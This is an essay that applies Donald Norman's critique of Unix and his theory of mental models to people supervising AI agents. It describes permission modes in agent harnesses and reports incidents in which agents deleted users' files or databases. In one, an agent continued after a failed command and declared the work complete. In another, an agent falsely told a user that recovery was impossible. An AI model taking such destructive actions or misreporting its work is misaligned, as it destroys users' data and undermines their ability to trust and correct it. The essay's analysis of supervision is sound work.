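# Norman's critique of Unix and human oversight of AI agents that can delete, send or spend

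## Norman's complaint about Unix and how people supervise AI agents

In November 1981 the psychologist Donald A. Norman published "The Trouble with Unix" in *Datamation*, a magazine for people who worked with computers in business. Unix is an operating system, the software that manages a computer's files and runs its other programs. Norman thought its internal design was elegant but that it was a disaster for casual users. He argued that people lost work because Unix commands followed no consistent pattern and gave almost no sign of what they had done, and because nobody had given users a workable picture of how the system behaved.

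Forty-five years later, Norman's argument is worth applying to people who supervise AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands or calling software tools in a loop. Programmers use agents to write and test code, and other people use them to sort files, answer mail or buy things. Many agents work through a command line descended from the one Norman complained about, and some of the commands are the same. But the person in charge no longer types them. That person sets the task, perhaps approves some of the steps, and reads the results. If the agent deletes the wrong files, Norman's explanation may or may not still hold.

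### Unix, its command line and its deletions

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie developed Unix at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and Western Electric distributed it under licence. By 1981 it was a standard system in universities, and Norman expected it to spread to small businesses, schools and homes. Its users typed commands on a command line at a terminal and pressed Return. A program called the shell took the first word of the line as the name of another program and passed that program the rest. For example, `rm letter` started the program `rm`, short for "remove", which deleted the file "letter".

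The shell processed the line a user typed before passing it to a program. An asterisk stood for any run of characters, so the shell replaced `paper*` with the names of all the files in the current directory (the folder the user was working in) that began with "paper". A greater-than sign sent a program's output to a file instead of the screen. Features like these let people build powerful tools out of simple programs, which Norman admired. They also meant that the instruction a program received could differ a good deal from what the user had typed.

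`rm` removed the file's name from its directory, and once a file had no names left, the system could reuse its disk space. Standard Unix had no wastebasket, so a deleted file was lost unless somebody had made a backup.

Norman held degrees in electrical engineering, directed the cognitive science program at the University of California, San Diego, and had used computers heavily for twenty years. Even so, he had copied an old file over a new one, transferred a file into itself until the system collapsed, and emptied a directory by typing one space too many. In a boxed note beside the article, he described himself as a friend of Unix and wrote that he would use no other system. But he was annoyed that its designers had put so much care into the file structure and the shell and so little into what the user dealt with at the keyboard.

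### How people lost their work

Norman's most famous example is the extra space. To delete every file whose name starts with "paper", a user types `rm paper*`. If the user accidentally types `rm paper *`, with a space before the asterisk, the shell treats "paper" and the asterisk as separate items. It expands the asterisk into the name of every file in the directory, and `rm` deletes them all. Norman wanted to know why nothing checked for this.

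Misunderstanding may not explain this example, because the person may have known exactly what an asterisk does. Psychologists call an error a slip when someone intends the right action but carries out a different one, and more knowledge of Unix would not have prevented this one.

`cat` causes a different kind of trouble. The name is short for "concatenate", and the program is meant to join files end to end. Given a single file, it displays the contents on the screen, and since standard Unix had no basic command for displaying a file, learners came to know `cat` as the way to view files. Viewing a file is harmless, but a user who wants to add file b to the end of file a might reasonably type `cat a b > a`. The shell empties a to prepare it for the output before `cat` reads it, so the original text is lost.

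The manual warned of that case but not of a similar one that Norman described. A user with four files, paper.1 to paper.4, wants to combine them into one and types `cat paper* > paper.all`. The pattern also matches paper.all, so the program starts copying the new file onto its own end, and the file grows until something fails. Here ignorance really is the cause. Someone who knew the order in which the shell does things would not type either command, but nothing on the screen shows that order.

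A simpler defect was that the commands for copying and moving files overwrote existing files without asking the user. `cp draft final` copied "draft" into a file named "final", replacing anything that file already contained. `mv`, which moves or renames files, did the same. Programmers could also confuse the order of the names, since `cp` takes the source first and the destination second, while the related text-copying function in C, the language Unix is written in, takes the destination first.

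Norman also complained about `ed`, the standard text editor, which he had used for a year to study how people cope with confusing software. Typing `ed` produced no greeting and no prompt. To add text, the user typed `a` and pressed Return, which put the editor into append mode. Every line typed then went into the document until the user typed a line containing only a full stop. The screen looked the same in append mode as in command mode, so people typed commands and full stops that ended up in the middle of their letters. This is a mode error, an action that suits one state of a system but is taken while the system is in another. A user could know the rule about full stops and still make this error because they didn't know which state the editor was in. In their own tutorial, the designers noted with some amusement that experienced programmers made it too.

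`ed` could also destroy an hour's work in one keystroke. It held the text in temporary storage until the user gave a command to write it to the disk, and in the version Norman described, `q` for "quit" ended the session at once, saved or not. A user who believed that typing something into the computer put it in the file had no reason to expect this. (Michael Lesk of Bell Labs, whose rebuttal ran in the same issue, answered that `ed` had for some years warned people who tried to quit without saving.)

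The oddest case is `dsw`, which removed files that users had occasionally created by accident with an invisible character in the name, and that `rm` could not easily delete. It went through the directory one file at a time and waited for a "yes" or "no" about each. Norman imagined a user who comes to an important file, thinks "yes, I had better keep that one", and types "yes", which deletes it. The program did not start by reminding users what each answer did, and its name, which stood for "delete from switches", did not help. Of all the 1981 examples, this one is closest to the position of someone supervising an agent. The program waited for a human decision before each deletion, but the user could still lose a file by answering whether to keep it instead of whether to delete it.

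Norman's evidence is a set of well-chosen accidents, drawn from his own experience and the complaints of colleagues he had canvassed over a computer network. He did not count how often each error happened or test whether better-informed users made fewer of them, and Lesk complained about the lack of experiments. The examples show that these losses could easily happen, but not what share of lost files came from misunderstanding and what share from clumsy typing.

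### Three principles and a private repair

After the examples, Norman offered designers three principles of "cognitive engineering", a discipline he said did not yet exist but should.

**A system should follow one set of rules throughout.** Unix shortened "copy" to `cp` and "move" to `mv`, but "concatenate" to `cat` and "editor" to `ed`, and it didn't shorten "date" or "echo" at all. The slash both stood for the top directory and separated one directory from the next. There was no common way to quit a program, and because the shell was itself a program, a user trying to quit something else could log off by mistake.

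Norman's advice to give the user an explicit model is the part of his article that matters most for agents. A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. Norman argued that users will form one in any case, and that if the designer doesn't supply it, they will make up their own, which is likely to be wrong. He thought designers couldn't count on people to understand the machinery, because scientists as well as secretaries might not know the difference between an editor's temporary storage and the permanent file. He also listed common errors in the models users make up. People assume that whatever they have typed is safely stored, credit the system with more intelligence than its designer knows it to have, and read more meaning into its messages, or the absence of messages, than anyone intended.

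Feedback belongs under the same principle. Norman says it helps users build the right model and keeps their idea of the current state in step with the actual state. In Unix, silence conventionally meant success. But silence followed both the command that opened the editor and the command that switched it into append mode, and Norman wrote that novices were never sure what it meant. `cp` and `mv` gave no warning before overwriting an existing file.

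**Provide memory aids.** People can hold about five to seven items in short-term memory, so a designer should not expect them to remember a message for long after it leaves the screen. Long-term memory holds far more items but needs a structure to organize them. Commands should therefore have names that describe what they do, and abbreviations should follow a single policy. Norman considered understanding the best memory aid.

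A draft had already circulated on Unix mailing lists that summer. Nowicki (1981) wrote in *Misunderstanding about Unix* that the three principles should be beyond dispute, although many designers ignored them. Writing from Berkeley, mark (1981) objected in *The truth about Unix* that Norman was comparing an outdated version of the system with a much newer one. When the printed article appeared, gwyn (1981) urged the experts on the list, in *Important article about UNIX*, to read it because a wide professional audience was about to do so.

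Norman had also done something practical. He rewrote his own copy of `rm` so that it stopped deleting. It moved the files into a directory with the name "deleted" and kept them there until he logged off, which gave him the rest of the session for second thoughts. He drew a double moral from this: no other operating system would have made it so easy to change a basic command, and none would have made it so necessary. (The newer version of Unix from Berkeley, he added, had since removed the need.)

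The repair fits poorly with the three principles, since it makes no command more consistent and teaches the user nothing. It helps a person who misunderstands the asterisk as much as one who hit the space bar by accident, because it reduces the harm from both errors without preventing either. The article therefore contains two remedies for lost work: improving what the user knows and reducing the harm an error does. If the second remedy works in a given case, that does not show that ignorance caused the error.

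### What an AI agent consists of

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot delete anything on its own. A second program, the harness, turns it into an agent. The harness runs the model's commands, applies permission rules and shows the user what happened. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes it as a scaffold that manages the model's context, tools and control flow. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses.

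Bolin (2026) describes the sequence in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder, and sends it all to the model as one long text. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular inputs. The harness runs each tool call, adds the result to the text and sends it all to the model again, until the model returns a final message. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

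In Bolin's worked example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model's first tool call runs the shell command `cat README.md`. Norman complained about using `cat` to look at files, and it is still used that way.

The model only makes requests, which the harness can refuse. Anthropic explains that the harness, not the model, enforces permission rules in Claude Code. A user's instructions affect what the model attempts but not what the harness allows. Typing "don't touch the archive folder" may feel as much like forbidding access as setting a rule that blocks it, but only the rule makes the harness refuse the request.

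Where the rules call for a human decision, the harness shows a permission prompt, which is a request that the user allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. The alternative is auto-approval, a setting under which the agent acts without asking the user first. Most harnesses offer degrees of it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code, of which these four show the range:

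| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files, and little else |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing, and common file commands inside the working folder, including `rm`, `mv` and `cp` |
| Auto | Most actions; a second model reviews the riskier kinds and blocks some of them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Even in the last of these modes, the harness stops for an `rm` aimed at the user's whole home directory, which is roughly the check Norman was asking for. A line at the bottom of the screen shows the active mode, and one key combination cycles through the modes. When a shell command comes up for approval in Manual mode, the user can also approve it and switch to auto mode in a single answer, which determines who will review later commands.

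According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, new interactive sessions in recent versions start in auto mode unless the user has chosen otherwise. A University of Maryland course page still tells students that Claude Code asks their permission before it does anything risky. That is a fair description of Manual mode, but in auto mode the second model does most of that reviewing, and in accept-edits mode a deletion inside the project goes through without review. A student who thought the description applied to every mode would have the kind of mental model Norman worried about.

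### One session, step by step

Suppose a researcher has a folder containing paper.1, paper.2, paper.3 and paper.final, and asks an agent in Manual mode to clear out the old drafts. The session is invented, but its controls are Claude Code's.

1. *Setting up.* The researcher starts the harness in the folder. **The person can intervene here** by choosing the mode and by adding rules that block certain commands in every mode.
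2. *The request.* The researcher types the task. **The wording is also a control**, though a weaker one: "old drafts" leaves the model to work out which files count.
3. *A look round.* The model requests a list of the files. This only reads, so the harness runs it without a prompt. **The person can watch**, and can press Escape to stop the agent.
4. *The deletion.* The model requests `rm paper*`, which would take paper.final too. The harness halts and displays the command. **The person can allow it, refuse it or redirect the agent.** Nothing further happens until the researcher answers.
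5. *Execution.* If the researcher allows it, the harness runs the command. **Escape still cancels a running command**, but deleting four small files takes less time than reaching for the key. If the researcher types a correction instead, the harness holds it until the command has finished.
6. *The result.* `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, now as in 1981, and the harness passes that empty result to the model. The model may ask for another listing to check the folder, or may not.
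7. *The report.* The model produces a closing message, perhaps that it has removed the old drafts, and control returns to the researcher. **The person can inspect the folder** and, for some kinds of change, go back. Claude Code can rewind the agent's edits to files, but not what the agent has done to a database or a remote service.

The work waits for a person only at the fourth step, and whether that step occurs depends on the first. In accept-edits mode, the harness would have run `rm paper*` directly. In auto mode, the command would have gone to the second model, whose default block list includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The researcher would then be relying on that model to judge whether "old drafts" covered this file.

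The researcher has more to predict than Norman's users did. Norman's users had to know what a command would do. The researcher has to know that too, at least at step four, and also has to guess which command the model will choose and know whether the harness will ask before running it. A wrong belief about any of these could lead to a lost file. The file could also be lost because the researcher understood all of this but approved the command without paying attention, or because the agent ignored a clear instruction to leave paper.final alone. A second copy of the folder would have made any of these losses easy to reverse.

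According to the mismatch explanation, a loss happened because the person's mental model was wrong, and a correct one would have prevented it. This explains the loss from `cat a b > a` well, but it poorly explains the loss from the stray space in `rm paper *`. Does it fit the supervisor of an AI agent that has deleted, sent or spent something it should not have?

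## How a wrong mental model leads to lost work

Norman gave mental models only a few sentences in "The Trouble with Unix", as advice to designers. He developed the idea over the next five years in papers on human error and interface design, and those papers make it possible to set out his explanation of lost work step by step. This is useful because the steps can fail separately, so a user can misunderstand a system for years without losing anything, or wipe out a directory despite understanding the system perfectly.

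### What users have to go on

Norman's chapter "Some Observations on Mental Models" (1983) describes mental models, the working ideas that people form of the things they use. He wrote that these models have "predictive and explanatory power", in a passage that the lecture slides *Mental Models* reproduce. But the people he had watched using pocket calculators had incomplete, unstable models with a fair amount of superstition in them. Some pressed the clear key several times when they needed to press it only once, because the extra presses took little effort and spared them from working out whether one was enough.

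Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, distinguished the user's model of a system from the designer's model and the system image. The designer's model is the designer's conception of how the system works. The system image is everything the system shows the user, including its controls, displays, error messages and manuals. Users never see the designer's model. They build their own from the system image and from what they already know about similar machines, so a misleading system image can lead them to wrong conclusions even when they reason sensibly. Norman added that people do not always read the documentation, so the parts of the system they cannot avoid seeing must convey most of what they need to know.

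Norman's own refrigerator shows how a wrong mental model can form. It had two compartments and two controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food". A user would assume that each control set the temperature of one compartment, but in Norman's experience each affected both. He suspected that the refrigerator had a single cooling mechanism and a single thermostat, with one control setting the thermostat and the other dividing the cold air between the compartments. The instruction plate did not explain this. The temperature took 24 hours to settle after each adjustment, so he could hardly learn by trial and error.

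Norman described the user's difficulty as two gulfs. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and the actions the system accepts. To cross it, the person has to turn a goal into an intention, work out a sequence of actions and carry them out. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and what the person needs to know. To cross it, the person has to notice the display, interpret it and compare the result with the goal. These six steps, together with setting the goal, make seven stages. Norman offered them as an approximation, since people skip and repeat stages. He also pointed out that someone monitoring a running process starts with evaluation. An indicator moves or an alarm sounds, and the operator makes a diagnosis before deciding what to do.

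A user who wants to delete some old drafts on a Unix machine has to cross both gulfs. The user thinks in terms of drafts, but the shell accepts only characters, so the user must find the characters that pick out those files and no others. `rm` then finishes without printing anything. To see what it did, the user has to list the directory, which takes another command and a reason to type it. In a similar example Norman gives from word processing, a writer who dislikes the look of a letter changes the formatting codes in the file, then has to format and print it before learning whether it looks any better.

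Designers can narrow the gulfs by making the system accept commands and display results in terms closer to the user's goals, and users can narrow them by learning. Norman thought a good mental model helped in both cases because it let a person work out possible actions and predict the system's responses.

### The argument in six steps

Norman never set out his explanation of lost work as a list, but the 1981 article and the later papers support this one:

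1. Everyone who uses a system forms a mental model of it.
2. If the system image gives them little help, the model is likely to be wrong.
3. People choose their actions by consulting the model.
4. The system neither checks the action nor shows the user what state it is in.
5. Nobody can reverse the effect.
6. So the user loses work.

A user who has learned that `cat` combines files might run `cat a b > a`, reasonably inferring that the command will read both files before writing anything. The shell instead empties `a` first, without asking or telling the user, and standard Unix keeps no earlier version to restore.

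A wrong mental model leads to lost work only when the user gives a destructive command, the system allows it, and the result can't be undone. Norman had no usable model of his refrigerator, but the worst that could happen was that some food would spoil. Someone who believes that `cp` refuses to overwrite existing files loses nothing important until they copy over a file that matters, and even then a backup from that morning would limit the damage to a few hours' work.

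The last steps can also lead to lost work without the first three. An unchecked, irreversible command destroys a file whether the person typed it out of ignorance or because a finger slipped. An investigator who finds that a system had no check and no undo has explained why an error did so much damage, but not why the person made it. To attribute the error to a wrong mental model, the investigator also has to know what the person believed at the time and judge whether a correct belief would have led to a different action.

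### Slips, mistakes and mode errors

In "Categorization of Action Slips" (1981) and "Design Rules Based on Analyses of Human Error" (1983), Norman distinguished slips, in which a person does something they didn't intend, from mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong, often because the person's mental model is wrong. Better knowledge can prevent mistakes but does little to prevent slips.

Mode errors are harder to classify. Norman called them slips, because the person misjudges the situation and then does what would have been correct if they had judged it rightly. Teaching the rules again won't help someone who is wrong only about the current state, so Norman's remedy was better feedback.

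His Unix examples sort like this:

| Example | Type of error | Would a correct mental model have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| `rm paper *` | Slip | No |
| `cat a b > a` | Mistake | Yes |
| `cat paper* > paper.all` | Mistake | Yes |
| Typing commands while `ed` is in append mode | Mode error | Only if the user also knew the current mode |
| Typing `q` in `ed` before saving | Mistake if the user thought the text was already on the disk; slip if the user forgot to save | Only in the first case |
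| Copying over an existing file with `cp` | Mistake if the user expected `cp` to refuse; slip if the user reversed the two names | Only in the first case |
| Answering "yes" to `dsw` to keep a file | Mistake if the user thought "yes" meant keep; slip if the user knew better and lost track | Only in the first case |

Only the two `cat` commands are clear failures of the user's model. The example people remember, the stray space in `rm paper *`, was evidently a common accident. Langston (1981), who looked after a Unix system with many novice users, routinely warned them about `rm * .bak`, where a misplaced space makes the command delete everything instead of just the backup files.

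The mismatch explanation is useful only if it distinguishes accidents in which the person held a specific false belief about what the system would do. One could argue that the stray space also reflects a faulty model, because a person who really understood how unforgiving the shell is would have typed more carefully. But one can say after any accident that the victim underestimated the danger, so by that reasoning the explanation would apply to every accident.

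In each of the last three rows of the table, the ignorant user and the absent-minded user type the same keys and lose the same file, so a log of the commands could not distinguish them. It also could not pick out a user who knows exactly how `cp` behaves but has forgotten that a file called "final" already exists. To classify these losses, we need to know what the person was thinking, and their later account may not be reliable.

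### Experiments on whether a correct model helps

Norman had not tested whether a better mental model improves performance, but psychologists soon began to. In "Mental Models and Problem Solving in Using a Calculator" (1983), Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran taught novices to use a calculator that stores numbers in a stack, so the user enters the numbers before the operation. Some novices learned only step-by-step procedures, while others also learned how the stack worked. Knowing about the stack made little difference on routine problems but helped on unfamiliar ones, where the learner had to invent a method.

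In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, a University of Arizona study, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught 40 people to operate a small panel of switches, buttons and lights to make one light flash. Half of them learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied an explanation in which the panel controlled the phasers on the starship Enterprise from *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to an energy booster and then to two accumulators, and a selector determined which accumulator supplied the phasers. This group had to pass a quiz on the explanation before going on.

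Both groups then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. They took two tests that day, and 37 of the 40 participants returned a week later for another.

| Measure | Learned the model first | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses over all three tests | 80% | 67% |
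| Correct responses after a week | 79% | 71% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |
| Available shortcuts taken after a week | 48% | 16% |

The model clearly helped, but training times differed reliably on only three of the ten procedures. These were the first procedure and the first two that required switching to the second accumulator because the chosen one had failed. On one of these, people who had learned by rote took 380 seconds, compared with 137 for people who knew what an accumulator was for. The explanation did not save time overall, because it took an average of 1,141 seconds to learn and shortened the rest of the training by only about 760.

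People given the model were also more likely to conclude, without pressing the firing button, that a malfunction had disabled the device when they could still have made it work. The model group made fewer errors overall, but this kind made up 28% of them, compared with 5% in the rote group (roughly 49 cases against 15). Kieras and Bovair concluded that a model can impair some aspects of performance. A likely reason is that people who had an explanation of the device felt able to diagnose a fault without testing it.

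Another result weakens Norman's argument by showing that people who have a model don't always act on it. In one malfunction, the phasers themselves were dead. A light showed that the main accumulator was working, so anyone reasoning from the model could tell that trying the second accumulator was pointless. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. A week later, 11% of the model group handled this malfunction correctly, compared with 21% of the rote group. The model group seems to have adopted a rule of thumb, "if one doesn't work, try the other", and stopped using the model.

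In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. The five who knew the model all started with the main accumulator and made the light flash after an average of 7.4 actions, close to the minimum of 7. Four of the five who didn't know the model found the other method first, after an average of 26 actions, though it required only 5. On their first pass through the malfunctions, people without the model needed about 23 actions per malfunction, and people with it needed about 9. By the last pass, both groups needed about 8.

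People without the model therefore caught up by trial and error, which they could do because pressing the wrong button on the panel broke nothing. On a Unix machine, the same exploration could empty a directory. A good model matters more on a system where mistakes are destructive, because people cannot safely learn by making them. This is an inference from the results, though, and neither experiment measured it, since participants had nothing to lose.

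The phasers were fictional, and a laboratory computer simulated the whole device. A simple story helped people by letting them work out which switches to use, and Kieras and Bovair argued that a superficial model could do this as well as a deep one. They compared it with the telephone, which almost everyone can use even though hardly anyone can explain how it works. So a "correct" model in Norman's argument has to correctly predict the results of the actions the user is considering, but it need not be technically complete. A Unix user who knows that the shell empties the destination file first can avoid `cat a b > a` without knowing how disks work.

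### The replies from Unix programmers

Unix programmers began arguing with Norman in the summer of 1981, when his draft reached their mailing lists. Some, but not all, of their objections seriously weaken particular steps of his argument.

**Are users' models likely to be wrong?** Dennis Ritchie, one of the designers, had described the interface in *The UNIX Time-sharing System* as "clean and relatively surprise-free", though he also called it terse to the point of being cryptic. If he was right about surprises, users should have had little trouble predicting what commands would do. Michael Lesk argued in a rebuttal in *Datamation*, as Cole (2020) recalled decades later in *A Paper by dmr in 1984*, that people new to computers simply accept Unix as it is. Cole thought that the people who struggled were those who arrived with expectations from another system, and that Norman's complaint was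 a preference for whatever one learned first.

This plausibly explains where many wrong models come from, and Norman held that prior knowledge shapes them. But a wrong model brought from another system can still lead a user to delete a file. The explanation also fits some of his examples better than others, since someone who has never used another system could still assume that `cat` reads its files before the shell empties one of them.

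Michaelson (2018), a programmer, recalls in *man-page style* hearing Lesk describe tests in which people trained in typed commands became significantly more productive than those using menus. He warns that he might be misremembering. Even if he remembered correctly, higher productivity doesn't imply less lost work, since a fast interface can also let users make destructive errors quickly.

In *Reply to UNIX Objections*, Ned Horvath, posting as ech (1982), thought the manual already gave users the help they needed. He rarely looked up the commands he used every day but did look up the others, much as a lawyer keeps a law library close at hand. This is sensible advice for people who know they're unsure, but it helps less when someone is confident in a false belief and sees no reason to open the manual.

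Horvath also observed that Unix served a certain group of people well. Norman conceded something similar in 1986, when he wrote that conceptual models were probably important only for learning and troubleshooting, and that experts could usually manage without them. If so, a wrong model explains a novice's losses better than an expert's. Experts still make slips and mode errors, as the designers of `ed` admitted about themselves, and they use the same commands, which run without checks.

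Lesk's correction about quitting `ed` without saving removes one of Norman's examples of Unix failing to check. Bill Nowicki objected more generally. He argued that every layer of a computer system has an interface to the layer above it, and that Unix provided simple, powerful operations on which others could build something friendlier. In his view, a level suited to systems programmers was wrong for casual users, so Norman should have criticised the way people used Unix rather than Unix itself.

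Nowicki was right that checks could sit in a higher layer, and Langston had built one. His novices used a command named `del`, which listed all the files it was about to delete and waited for confirmation. The list mattered as much as the question because it showed users, before anything was deleted, which files the asterisk had matched. But a separate layer protects only the people who use it. About once a week, someone came to Langston, excited to have discovered a wonderful command named `rm` that did not ask for confirmation. He and his colleagues smiled and gave them the warning about the stray space.

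`rm` was also limited in what it could check, because the shell expanded the asterisk first. It received the same list of files whether the user had typed fifty names or a single asterisk. Cosell (1982) named this arrangement as one of two features that made Unix "disaster-prone". Nowicki's point about layers supports Norman here, because the layer that deleted the files lacked the information needed for a useful confirmation question.

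Cosell's other complaint was that Unix did not keep numbered versions of files. Some months earlier, Nowicki had described a Unix command interpreter, written by two Stanford students, that let users restore deleted files until they chose to remove them for good and kept older versions as backups. So file loss was irreversible in Unix as distributed, but a skilled user could change that, as Norman had done with his own `rm`. Nowicki thought it a real shame that users had to do this for themselves and that each site kept reinventing the same improvements.

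Langston joked that a three-line script renaming `cat`, `rm` and `grep` could fix everything wrong with Unix. A few days later, Cosell, who sided with the critics, complained that people who thought renaming `rm` to `del` had any bearing on the real problem had missed the point. He wrote that the individual complaints illustrated a general disorder in how commands handled names, options and defaults, and the harm that followed when users made simple, innocent errors.

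This counts against Norman's emphasis on command names, which took up a good deal of his article. But the argument about lost work does not depend on names, and by 1986 he was calling them a second-order issue. His example was VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, whose commands he thought showed how not to choose names. It succeeded anyway because accountants understood at once what a spreadsheet was. The names also mattered little, he added, because most people used VisiCalc often and many of them used no other program. Neither was true of the casual Unix users he had written about in 1981.

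He also conceded in the same chapter that designing a coherent model is fairly easy for a specialised tool such as a spreadsheet, but might be impossible for a general-purpose system with almost unlimited uses, such as an operating system. If he was right, designers may be able to give users of such a system an explicit model, as he had urged in 1981, only for particular uses of it.

Horvath questioned whether Norman had any evidence. He worked with experimental psychologists every day, and contrasted their experiments with what he called broadsides like Norman's. He also objected to comparing a real system with an ideal one. If Unix was bad, he wanted to know what to build instead and how to measure the improvement. This is the most damaging reply, although it does not show that any step in Norman's argument is false. The Arizona experiments answered part of the complaint, but they did not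 involve Unix or any loss.

### Norman's later view

Norman's own account of the reaction changed over the years. In a piece for Datamation (1982), he wrote that somebody had copied the draft from his computer, where users could read one another's files, and sent it across the country without asking him. He received 32 single-spaced pages of messages. Most of them, he wrote, were complimentary, and the most useful exchanges were with people at Bell Laboratories. They corrected the description of Unix that accompanied his article and showed him their rebuttal, which he thought was good, before it appeared.

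Twelve years later Norman wrote the foreword to *The UNIX-HATERS Handbook* (Garfinkel, Weise and Strassmann, 1994), a book of complaints by exasperated programmers. There he described the messages as more than thirty pages of "taunts and jibes" and said he had to defend himself in front of an overfilled auditorium at Bell Labs. Both accounts can be partly true, but he wrote the first within months of the events and the second as a joke among friends, so the first is the safer guide to what people said.

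In the foreword, Norman blamed the trouble on Unix's popularity and did not return to mental models. A few people had designed Unix for their own laboratories, at a time when many users worked at a teletype that printed ten capital letters a second and nobody cared much about interfaces. Then everyone else started using it. This explanation is kinder than the one he gave in 1981, and it helps explain the wrong models. The system image had been adequate for people who already shared the designers' model, and it stayed much the same when the users changed.

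Norman still thought the interface was horrible, but he admitted to a love-hate relationship with Unix. He missed writing long and exotic command strings, and he judged all the other commercial systems to be worse. Horvath, who had wanted Unix compared with something real, could have taken that judgment as an answer. By then Norman worked at Apple and used a Macintosh. He ended the foreword with a Macintosh error message in which an application had unexpectedly quit because of error number –1 and the only available reply was "OK?"

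## What a person supervising an agent has to understand

In 1994, the year his foreword to the *Handbook* appeared, Norman also published *How Might People Interact with Agents*, an essay on programs that would answer mail, schedule meetings, reserve hotel rooms and make payments without asking their owners about each step. He expected the main difficulties to be social. People would fear losing control, and they would expect too much of agents because they tend to credit anything that acts intelligently with human understanding.

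Norman's remedy was a good conceptual model, as it had been for Unix. People should be able to find out what an agent had done for them, trace the sequence of its actions and undo any they objected to. They should also be confident that it would take no expensive or unwanted action without their explicit permission. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide all this.

Supervising an agent is hard partly because the supervisor has to predict four things: how the files and systems are arranged, how the agent will interpret an instruction, what the permission settings will allow, and what the agent assumes about the files.

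### Four things to predict

The environment includes files, the links between them, passwords and other credentials, and the difference between a test system and a live one. Norman's users had to know about this too, but they had usually put the files there themselves and named them in each command. An agent works across more of the environment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing file access. In one, a folder was misleading because Apple's iCloud had left empty placeholders on the user's disk in place of 110 legal documents. Anthropic's Cowork agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals.

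Unix used fixed rules to turn a typed line into an action, so it had no real counterpart to an agent's interpretation of an instruction. One user in the same collection asked Claude Code to remove a directory only if it was empty, but it removed a full one. Another asked it to reorganise a folder, and it deleted years of teaching materials that it could not categorise instead of archiving them. Both users may have understood `rm` perfectly well, but they did not predict that the agent would use it.

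Permission settings are easier to learn because a programmer wrote the rules, but their details can still mislead. In *Feature Request (antigravity-cli & antigravity 2)*, a user of Google's Antigravity agent asks for a change in how it handles the tilde (`~`), which is Unix shell shorthand for the user's home directory. People use the tilde in permission rules such as `write_file(~/.cargo)`, but the harness does not expand it, so the rule looks active but never matches anything. That mistake only withholds a permission. Zhong and colleagues' collection includes a worse case, in which Claude Code rules blocked a file under its relative path but let the agent reach it under its full path.

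Finally, the supervisor has to understand what the agent believes about its environment. The model learns about the disk only through text from the harness, so its beliefs can be false or out of date. "Belief" here means an assumption that the agent's commands depend on, and leaves open whether language models have beliefs as people do.

A Claude Code user interrupted the agent while it was working, which made the shell lose track of the current folder. The agent's next deletion, `rm -rf *`, ran in the main project folder instead of a subfolder of build files. This resembles a mode error, since the command suited a state the system was no longer in. The case is also awkward for anyone who recommends closer supervision, because the supervisor's own intervention left the agent wrong about which folder it was in.

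Norman's explanation of lost work can apply with the agent in the user's place. The agent issues a command based on a wrong picture of the system, nothing checks the command, and nobody can reverse it. The person supervising the agent may have an accurate idea of the files and still lose them. The person's own misunderstanding explains the loss only if they also had a false belief, perhaps about how carefully the agent would check its work, and would have stepped in had they known the truth.

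### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

On 21 July 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost his files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) and Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, give the sequence:

1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder.
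2. The agent replied that it could not rename a folder from inside it. It proposed to create a new folder and move the files there.
3. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded.
4. It moved the files one by one. When the destination does not exist, the Windows `move` command treats its name as a new name for the file. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.
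5. The agent listed the original folder, found it empty and declared this stage of the work complete.
6. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the changes. It searched for the files in a folder that had never existed, then told him it had lost his data.

The agent acted as though the new folder existed and held the files. It did list the source folder, but that folder would be empty whether the move had succeeded or failed in this way, so the listing was almost useless as a check. Listing the destination would have exposed the failure. Gupta concluded that the agent should have confirmed that `mkdir` had worked before relying on it.

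One reader in the forum thread *Another AI fail* disputed this account of the mechanics, insisting that the move commands would have produced errors. If so, the agent continued despite further evidence that something was wrong, which makes its performance worse but does not change the false belief behind it.

The plan Gupta saw was sensible, and even an expert on the Windows `move` command would have had no reason to object to it without knowing that `mkdir` had failed. Gupta could have checked that the new folder existed before letting the moves begin, but only someone who doubted that the agent would notice a failed command would think to do so. If he assumed that it would notice, the mismatch explanation applies to his model of the agent rather than his model of Windows. WinBuzzer does not report what he assumed.

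Vanlightly calls the agent's condition "mental model drift" and points out that it makes the agent a poor choice for repairing the damage, because the agent would work from the same false picture. Another loss that month supports his point. An agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, and told him that restoring an earlier version was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered his data.

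### The directory named "~"

The misunderstanding in the second case concerned a single character. Docker, a software company, describes a bug report of 28 November 2025 in which Claude Code had accidentally created a directory named `~` (a tilde). The agent later tried to delete it by running `rm -rf ~`. The letters after the hyphen tell `rm` to delete a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. But the shell replaced the tilde with the path of the user's home directory before `rm` started, so `rm` deleted the user's personal files. Zhong and colleagues describe the target in one such case as a file, but the shell would have treated it the same way.

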